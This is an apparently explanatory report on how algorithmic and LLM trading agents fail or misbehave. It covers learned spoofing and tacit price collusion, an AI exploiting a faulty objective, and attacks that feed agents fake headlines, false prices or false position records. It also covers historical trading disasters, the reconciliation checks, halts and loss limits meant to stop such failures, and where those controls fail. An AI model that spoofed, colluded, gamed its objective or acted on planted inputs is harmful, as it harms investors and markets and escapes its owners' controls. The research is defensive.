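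Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during American market hours, that would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulators rather than live markets. That saves time, but programs that learn in separate simulators never adapt to each other. Cartea and colleagues found that two market makers trained offline sometimes coordinated their spoofing and sometimes interfered with each other, depending on their starting inventories. The two did coordinate when they learned while trading.

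Other methods need less training. The pump-and-dump agent needed only 10,500 practice trades. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models setting prices for competing products reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Those models were selling consumer goods and could see each other's prices directly, whereas a trader in a busy market sees only the combined effect of everyone's orders.

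Dou and colleagues tested two to nine competing programs and found that collusion generally weakened as the number grew. Human traders have colluded in larger groups, but unlike the programs, they could talk to each other. In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. More than 30 firms later paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits.

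A single program learning to manipulate prices is easier to imagine in a real market than programs learning to collude, because manipulation doesn't depend on a rival's cooperation. None of these experiments shows how often either happens with real money.

### What the Dutch regulator sees and expects

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) treats both manipulation and collusion by algorithms as risks that firms should already guard against. Its report *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) describes machine learning as widespread in algorithmic trading, but fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread". Humans typically still design the approvals and controls around such systems. The report came out a month before Robinhood let its customers connect AI agents.

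The AFM describes how a self-learning program could discover spoofing or learn to collude tacitly, but its example of a program exploiting a faulty objective comes from a boat-racing game, where the AI drove in circles to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. The AFM also distinguishes collusion from similar models making the same trades at the same time.

It also warns that programs may learn to recognise large orders and trade ahead of them. A pension fund that buys a million shares usually splits the order into small pieces, which can leave a pattern that a program could detect without inside information. If the program then buys first and raises the fund's average price by 5 cents per share, the fund pays an extra $50,000.

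European rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms, and the AFM holds firms fully responsible for what self-learning models do. It wants firms to be able to show that safeguards still work after a model goes live and after each retraining, and to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. It also proposes that every AI agent able to send or cancel orders should have a named person or company answerable for it.

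The AFM also advises regulators to monitor how models behave in live trading and not to rely only on built-in constraints. It warns that harmful behaviour may survive these constraints and that later training can weaken them. An agent that has learned not to spoof, like Byrd's, would therefore need new tests each time its owner retrains it for higher profit.

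## What happens when an agent's inputs or position records are false

Spoofing works because other traders act on an order book that misrepresents supply and demand. A false news story or price can mislead a trading agent in the same way. A false record of what the agent owns can do more damage, because the agent uses that record to decide when to stop trading.

Suppose an agent has $5,000 in cash and no shares, but a fault makes its record show ten shares at $100 each. The agent expects the price to fall, so it sells ten shares. Since the account has none, this is a short sale, in which the broker lends the account ten shares to sell and the agent must buy them back later. Normally the record would change after the sale and the agent would stop. But the faulty record still shows ten shares, so the agent sells ten more the next day and ten more the day after.

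After 20 days at a steady price, the account holds $25,000 in cash and owes 200 shares. Anyone who looks only at the cash sees a fivefold increase. If the price then rises 10%, buying the shares back costs $22,000, so the account is worth $3,000, or 40% less than at the start. If the price rose 25% instead, the account would be worth nothing. Each sale made sense for an agent that owned ten shares and expected their price to fall.

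A record stuck at zero makes the agent keep buying instead. An agent that can't borrow eventually has to stop buying because it runs out of cash. Short sales bring in cash, so the agent's own figures give it no reason to stop selling short.

### Two agents with false position records

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested the effects of false inputs and false position records on two LLM trading agents. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in a replay of October 2025. The researchers introduced one fault at a time and left everything else unchanged.

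| Return in October 2025 | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Reversed preferences in the agent's instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| False trades in the file of past positions | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| False report of current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

In the last test, the procedural agent's record always showed that it held shares. The agent kept selling, and because the simulator allowed short sales, it owed more and more shares while the market rose. Its reported cash increased, but the account shrank to $1,928.82. At its worst, the account was down 92% from its peak.

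Even the Sharpe ratio did not reveal the loss, because it was still positive at 1.98. The ratio uses the simple average of daily returns, which can be positive when an account has lost most of its money. An account that falls 80% one day and doubles the next has an average daily return of 10%, but it has lost 60% of its capital.

The adaptive agent's record always showed that it held none of one share, so it kept buying that share. It earned 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without the fault, so an owner who checked only the return would have had no reason to look for a problem. But its largest holding reached 63% of the account, compared with 39% without the fault. A 20% fall in that holding would have cost it 13% of the account instead of 8%.

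False trades in the position file caused a less noticeable loss. The adaptive agent earned 1.9% instead of 7.8%, and its annual volatility fell from 13.7% to 10.9%. To its owner, this would have looked like a mediocre month of cautious trading.

The 61% loss is probably larger than an agent would suffer at an ordinary stockbroker. The procedural agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account, while American rules limit initial leverage on shares to two to one, as Wang and Saxena note. A broker enforcing this limit would have refused many of the sales. Some cryptocurrency exchanges allow much more borrowing, so an agent there could come closer to the simulated loss.

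A single month is also too short to measure these agents' skill. Over a month, the typical error in an annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.5, so the fall in the adaptive agent's ratio from 5.72 to 5.28 when its record was false is too small to distinguish from chance. The annualised returns are meaningless because they assume that each agent would repeat its October result every month, which turns the adaptive agent's 7.8% gain into 150% a year and the procedural agent's loss into −100%.

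Yan and colleagues also left out fees and the effect of orders on prices. The omission matters most for the test with altered instructions, in which the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47. At FINSABER's minimum commission of 99 cents an order, those trades would have cost $387, nearly 8% of the starting capital, turning the reported gain of 0.9% into a loss of about 7%.

None of this weakens the finding about false records much, because the direction of the errors follows from the set-up. If an agent's records always show a holding it is trying to sell, it will keep selling. How much it loses depends on the market, the broker's limits and how often it trades.

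### False news and false prices

In the same study, Yan and colleagues fed the adaptive agent false news while leaving share prices unchanged. With genuine news, the agent earned 11.6%. With false stories added, it earned 5.3%, less than the 7.8% it earned with no news. The procedural agent earned 5.8% with false news. The researchers describe this as close to its normal result, but the only fault-free returns they list for that agent are 0.91% and 0.99%, so it's unclear how the false stories affected it.

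Other experiments also found that a little false text can change trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one in which altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 points in the worst case. In another, 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade.

Yan and colleagues also tested false prices. On October 22, a compromised data service reported that Microsoft shares had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple shares 60% to $100. The adaptive agent bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the service reported Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45, and the agent sold everything for a recorded gain of $3,029. The gain was false because nobody in the market was selling Microsoft at $200.

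On the third day, the agent reported that it still held the nine Apple shares. Yan and colleagues attributed this to a memory failure. But their notes for that day also mention a portfolio reconciliation that showed a partial holding, so the agent may have read a false record instead of forgetting the sale. The cash and shares it reported totaled $5,689, only $21 more than the cash it had recorded the day before. Checking the account's total value would therefore have missed the error, which could have been found immediately by checking the number of Apple shares.

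### Options orders with a missing leg

Misleading text can do more damage to an options trade than to a share purchase because an options order involves more choices. Besides direction and size, the agent must choose the strike, the expiry date, the volatility it is willing to pay for and which contracts, known as legs, to combine. Poor choices here can cause a heavy loss even when the agent is right about the direction.

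In Wang and Saxena's main example, leaving out the protective put raises the largest possible loss from $4 a share to $99, or from $400 to $9,900 on 100 shares. With call options, leaving out the protective leg removes the limit on the loss, because a share price can rise indefinitely.

True statements can also lead an agent to drop the protective leg. Protective options usually expire worthless, so someone can truthfully call them a drag on returns, and a filter that looks for invented facts would not flag the claim.

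A false or overlooked number can also turn a correct forecast into a loss. Before a company announces its results, its options are often expensive because traders expect a large price move. In another of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call at a price that implies annual volatility of 80%. After the announcement, the implied volatility falls to 25%. Even if the share has risen, the agent loses money unless the rise is more than 8.7%. If someone misstates the volatility so that the call looks cheap, the owner can't spot the error on a price chart, because implied volatility has to be calculated from option prices.

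To find out how well existing systems guard against such orders, Wang and Saxena searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 765 repositories. They narrowed these to 468 with a keyword filter, then read those and kept the 215 that were options agents. They then examined 26 systems from all their sources: all eight broker interfaces they had found, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars from users, and nine less popular projects chosen for variety.

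Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard got full marks only if code, settings or the broker's policy enforced it outside the language model. It got partial marks if it was optional, if the agent could switch it off or if it relied on the model following an instruction. This distinction matters because misleading text reaches the model through the same input as its instructions.

Thirteen of the 26 systems could incur an unlimited loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces. Ten of the 22 that could place orders enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model, but only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss before a trade. None of the 26 verified where its text came from or compared its market data with a second source. Similarly, none of the 15 academic designs for share trading in an earlier study by Wang and Saxena described a halt that bypasses the model.

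A limit on order size doesn't prevent unlimited losses, because a single uncovered call can fall within it. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss had such a limit. Human approval may also fail to prevent these losses. Two of the broker interfaces required approval for every order and could still reach an unlimited loss. If an order is missing a leg, the customer who approves it sees what looks like a routine trade that brings in money.

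The scores come from public documents and code at one point in time, so a system may have safeguards that its makers haven't described. One person did the original scoring, and a language model helped score the systems added later. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent, so the study measures how much these systems could lose but not how often they do.

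### The agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency instead of a tip of about $300. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent and given it $50,000. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who asked for money on the social network X.

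Pash, who writes online as pashpashpash, explained the failure in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's software produced a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every further request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, but none mentioned the 52 million tokens. At Pash's suggestion, the agent read its old messages. It relearned from them that it had a habit of giving tokens away, but not how many it already had.

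Someone then asked for 4 SOL (another cryptocurrency), worth about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own token and only then checked its balance. It mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all to the stranger.

Others have explained the error differently. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) attributes it to a misplaced decimal point that turned 52,439 tokens into 52.4 million. But the agent sent its whole balance. Pash's explanation accounts for that, while a decimal error would have matched the balance only by coincidence. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) presents the case as an AI system misreading a plain-language instruction, but in Pash's account the agent understood the request and got its balance wrong. Pash at first suspected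 that someone had manipulated the agent, but concluded that nobody had. His account is the best evidence available because he had access to the agent's records, although he had a stake in how people saw the incident.

The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. The agent estimated it at about $250,000. The tokens were worth about $441,000 at the market price, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens. Publicity from the mistake increased trading in the token, and the fees helped raise the balance of the agent's wallet to over $300,000.

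### Faults in a working agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) records less dramatic faults in an LLM agent that traded simulated money at live prices from August to October 2026. Once, the broker's system returned a success code but no order number. The agent's software logged the order as submitted, and five single-use trading rules were used up on trades that never took place. Another time, the software displayed the time of an order, 16:27 on a Monday, as if the trade had already happened, but the trade took place at 09:34 the next day.

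A third fault left the account unprotected. Four strategies stayed in draft mode for days, so their stop-losses, which sell a share once its price falls to a set level, were never switched on. Every screen looked normal. The operator found all three faults by hand after the automatic checks missed them.

The agent found a different error in its own nightly review. One rule was meant to block further purchases once a holding reached 12% of the account. The rule set the limit as 12, but the system measured holdings as fractions, so a 20% holding counted as 0.2. Even a holding that made up the whole account would have counted as 1, so the limit could never have taken effect.

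Zhang's study covers one system and one operator over seven and a half weeks, so it can't show how common such faults are. But it shows that false records can arise without an attacker, and that a program can treat an order as sent, or a trade as done, when it isn't.

### Comparing the agent's record with the broker's

The direct remedy for a false position record is reconciliation, or comparing the program's own record of its cash, holdings and open orders with the broker's or exchange's records. European rules on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* require algorithmic trading firms to do this, in real time if the broker or exchange supplies its data in real time. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, explains that this helps firms find discrepancies early and calculate how much they really have at risk.

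Many exchanges offer a drop copy, a separate and nearly immediate report of a firm's trades and changes to its orders. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, recommends comparing the drop copy with the messages the trading program receives. If the two differ, the firm can act at once.

The arithmetic is simple. *FIDES-Live* (2026), a method for evaluating trading agents, recalculates an agent's account from its recorded trades:

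new holding = old holding + amount bought − amount sold

new cash = old cash − cost of purchases + proceeds of sales − fees.

This calculation would have exposed Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The agent's $300 purchase added about a thousandth to its balance, so nearly all of the 52 million tokens must have been there before the purchase. Comparing the balance with the wallet would not have helped, because the agent had read the balance correctly.

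However, a trade missing from the program's own list, such as a purchase whose confirmation never arrived, appears only in the broker's record, so a check against the list can't find it.

In the *TradeTrap* test that ended in a 61% loss, the simulator kept a correct log of trades while the agent read a false report. Comparing the two would have shown a mismatch from the start. If a separate program had blocked new orders until someone explained the difference, the agent could not have built up its debt of shares.

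A program that compares the agent's position records with the broker's needs to get the broker's data independently of the agent's data service. If it relies on that service and the service is faulty, it will compare one false record with another. It also has to allow for orders that the broker has received but not yet filled, or it will raise an alarm every time an order waits overnight. A daily comparison may be enough for an agent that trades once a day, but an agent that trades every minute could repeat an error hundreds of times before the next check.

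It is unknown how well reconciliation works for LLM agents in practice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that deliberately introduced faults and compared an agent's record with a broker's. It also reviewed record-keeping in agent designs, and those designs reported only the agent's own record of its positions.

To catch false prices, FIA recommends testing whether each price is recent and plausible given earlier prices, and blocking orders while someone investigates a suspicious one. A reported 61% fall in Microsoft's share price would fail this test, but a false price that is only 1% off might pass, so comparing prices with a second data source is safer.

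Reconciliation also can't detect a bad trade that the agent and the broker have both recorded correctly. If an agent sells a put without buying the protective one, its record will match the broker's, so blocking that order requires a limit on the largest possible loss.

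## Runaway orders and flash crashes

A program that fails to record that an order is complete will keep trading. This happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Over 45 minutes, its order router bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

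The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, traced the fault to changes Knight had made years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

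In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new trading scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old on-off flag, so that setting it to "yes" would now switch on the new code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the technician's work.

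When the new scheme started on August 1, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counting step, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but didn't pass this to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

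Knight's senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. On average, the position grew by more than $2 million every second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

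Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old code was still there, so the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A buyer that pushes a price up overpays, then pushes the price back down when it sells.

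In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 loss, Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the order screen had one box for an amount of money and another for a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each of which was worth about $7,684.

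The trader did check the value of the order, but a price feed was down, and the program had replaced the missing price with −1. It therefore showed a value of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. One was about the basket's total size, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found. A last window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

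| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits on the size of each share's order | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

A fixed limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked every order in it. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, and it stood at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders.

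The trading algorithm limited the damage because it was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people assigned to watch for such errors didn't find this one. The team that monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the error at 9:07, when a risk screen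 that should have shown plus $1.075 billion showed minus $800 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks and investment firms, had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the bank had lost on the trades.

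Both losses came from orders of the wrong size, not from a bad forecast or a badly chosen objective. Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm carried out the orders, and no control checked the total before the orders reached the market.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

A large automated sale can also make other programs sell. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4%, partly because of worries about European government debt. The value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had dropped from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

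At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. The fund used an algorithm with a simple target:

contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute.

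The algorithm ignored price and how long the sale should last. Its rule works if heavy trading means many buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If a group of traders trades the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute, volume rises by 10,000 and the algorithm sells 900 more, although no new buyers have entered the market.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the fund's contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. According to CNNMoney's (2010) report on the investigation, the fund's algorithm sent more sell orders as volume rose.

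The fund sold 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes. In a sale of similar size within the previous year, its algorithm took price and time into account and people did some of the trading. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took five hours, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*.

By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

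Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some firms had switched off their trading programs, so there were few buyers. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders from small investors, adding to the sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss because the price had moved by less than 60%.

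### Disagreement over the causes

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. They found 16 accounts that traded extremely often and rarely held contracts for long. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

That result is evidence that a sudden change in high-frequency trading didn't cause the crash, but it doesn't show that the traders were harmless. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. A market-making program trained with a strong inventory penalty would do the same. When many programs sell their inventory at once, they deepen the fall.

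Nanex, a market data company, questioned the fund's role, arguing that its algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study of the fund's trades which found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Another study found signs of unusually one-sided trading for hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

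In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the E-mini on May 6, 2010 and many other days. He pleaded guilty the next year. On the day of the crash, his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the market and moved them whenever the price approached, so that they wouldn't trade. At times these made up more than a fifth of all sell orders.

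Sarao's orders may have discouraged buyers and thinned the market, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of the crash. He used the same method on many days without a crash, and he switched his program off about five minutes before prices reached their low. The fund's sale into a thin market remains the best-supported explanation. However, the work by Kirilenko and colleagues is not independent confirmation of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper.

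### Forced selling in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a built-in source of automated selling. A trader can deposit $1,000, buy $10,000 of bitcoin futures and lose the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. The exchange's software closes, or "liquidates", the position shortly before that point so that the exchange isn't left with a debt. Each forced sale can push the price down to the level at which the next trader's position closes.

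On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000 that day, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders, the largest total on record. The traders themselves lost less than $19 billion because they had borrowed much of the money.

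Some traders lost their hedges. When an exchange can't sell a failed position for enough to cover its debts, it may close profitable positions on the other side. Suppose a trader owns one bitcoin and has bet on a fall in its price, so the two positions cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet at $110,000 and the price then drops to $105,000, the trader loses $5,000 that the bet would have offset.

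Prices on a single exchange caused further losses. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued traders' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated the positions of traders whose collateral had kept almost all its value on other markets. It later paid affected customers about $283 million. The token fell only after the wider market had reached its low, so its fall didn't start the crash.

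Liquidation software follows fixed rules, and that day's events could have happened without an AI model. The evidence on whether LLM trading agents could cause a crash comes from simulations.

### What published LLM designs leave out

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena rated 15 published agent designs with a method they call FARSIGHT. Four of its measures concern a crash: whether an agent would notice danger early, react quickly, contain its losses and recover afterwards. On these four measures, the designs received no credit in 39 of 60 ratings and full credit in none.

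These agents can be too slow to respond to a flash crash. TradingAgents, the most popular of these designs, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even with its fastest settings. The steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted about as long, so an agent that began its analysis at the start of that drop would have reached a decision when prices were near their lowest.

The seven designs with published code offer little more protection. None has code outside the language model that enforces a stop-loss or a position limit. The paper on one of them, QuantAgent, describes a separate risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code includes neither.

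These ratings show what developers will be missing if they copy the published designs. They cover papers and prototypes, so they don't account for what a company would add before trading real money. A broker's own limits might also stop some dangerous orders.

### Three models read a fake headline

Wang and Saxena gave three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a series of trading decisions. In each one, the model held 300 shares of a well-known company, saw the stock's recent prices, and could buy, sell or hold. In half the cases, it also saw an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

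With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and GPT sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, GPT never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

The researchers also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold every time they were shown it. Another was a 2013 message about explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold in response, while GPT nearly always held and usually explained that the news needed confirmation.

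Gemini sold 28% of the time when the message named Barack Obama, as the original did, and often identified the message as the 2013 hoax. It sold 96% of the time when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". Gemini had apparently recognised the old hoax from its training data instead of judging whether the message was credible, and that recognition would not help against a new hoax.

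Selling on unconfirmed bad news is sometimes right, because an investor who ignored every such report would lose money on the true ones. The danger to the market comes from hundreds of agents selling everything at the same time.

### 400 agents in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena built a market for one share with a true value of $100. Each second, the price moves in proportion to the difference between shares bought and shares sold, plus a little random noise. A group of value traders buys 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

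A steady sale therefore lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

If 120,000 shares are sold over ten minutes, the rate is 200 a second, and the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. If 400 agents each sell all 300 of their shares within four minutes, they sell the same 120,000 shares at 500 a second, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, at about 9.6%, partly because each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile.

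Every agent made a decision every four minutes and bought or sold as often as its model had in the earlier test. The researchers simulated three shocks: the fake headline, the ten-minute sale and a crash about as deep as the one in 2010. They ran each setting 50 times, and the table gives the average of each run's deepest fall below $100.

| 400 agents | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
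|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek with the exchange's pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek with loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek with an automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek with confirmation of news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The widely quoted result that agents nearly double a 2010-sized crash applies only to DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell after prices fell. GPT agents didn't trade on prices alone, so they had no effect on that crash. When the agents saw the headline, all three models caused a crash of their own. With 400 agents, the investors who owned them also lost money, ending up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares.

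American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, set here at 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. The fake headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Controls between the model and the market worked much better. The automatic halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. The loss limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together they prevented every crash that the agents would otherwise have caused or deepened. Requiring a second source for news stopped the headline crash but did not affect agents that sold because the price was falling.

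The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. When the researchers tried a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. One agent's sale pushed the next agent past its threshold, much as liquidations do on a cryptocurrency exchange. A limit that sells shares to protect one investor can therefore ruin a group of investors who all use it.

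Faster DeepSeek agents, which decided every minute instead of every four minutes, deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9% because they had more chances to sell before the price recovered. With the halt and the loss limits, the drop again stayed close to 9.2%.

The halt can also interrupt trading in calm markets, because the agents' ordinary trades can move the price sharply. With 400 Gemini agents, it was triggered an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. A less sensitive setting reduced this to 1.5.

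### Would it happen in a real market?

Several of the simulation's assumptions make a crash more likely. All the agents own the same share, each normally sells its whole holding in a single order, and they all decide equally often. When Wang and Saxena had the agents decide at different intervals, ranging from one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600.

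The number of agents needed also depends on the size of the market. The simulated share is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause the headline crash, which Wang and Saxena point out is only about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood.

That comparison makes a crash look easier than it would be. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, so 1,500 of them hold $45 million. At an average of about $1,700 each, more than 26,000 Robinhood accounts would need to have all their money in the same stock to sell as much. Crashing a small company's stock would take less money, and the accounts may grow.

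The agents' behaviour is also less certain than the table suggests, because it is based on only nine answers from a model in each market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash varied from 40% to 100%. The headline result is more secure, because in a separate test where GPT made a fresh decision for each agent as the simulated price moved, 200 agents again crashed the market in nine of ten runs.

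None of the three models could look for a second report before deciding. A stronger model with a search engine might check the headline first, as GPT seemed inclined to do with the White House hoax. But checking takes time, and copies of the hoax on other websites could look like confirmation.

Using several models helps only a little. A mixture of the three still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs with 200 agents. Different models may also make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten language models together had the forecasting value of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

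### Markets in which language models kept prices steady

Agents that behave alike don't always destabilise a market. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a classic experiment in which human traders often create bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the organisers buy back every share for 14.

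The share is always worth 14, because its average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of that price, the same rate that cash earns. A trader who pays 20 earns a lower rate than cash and loses 6 at the end.

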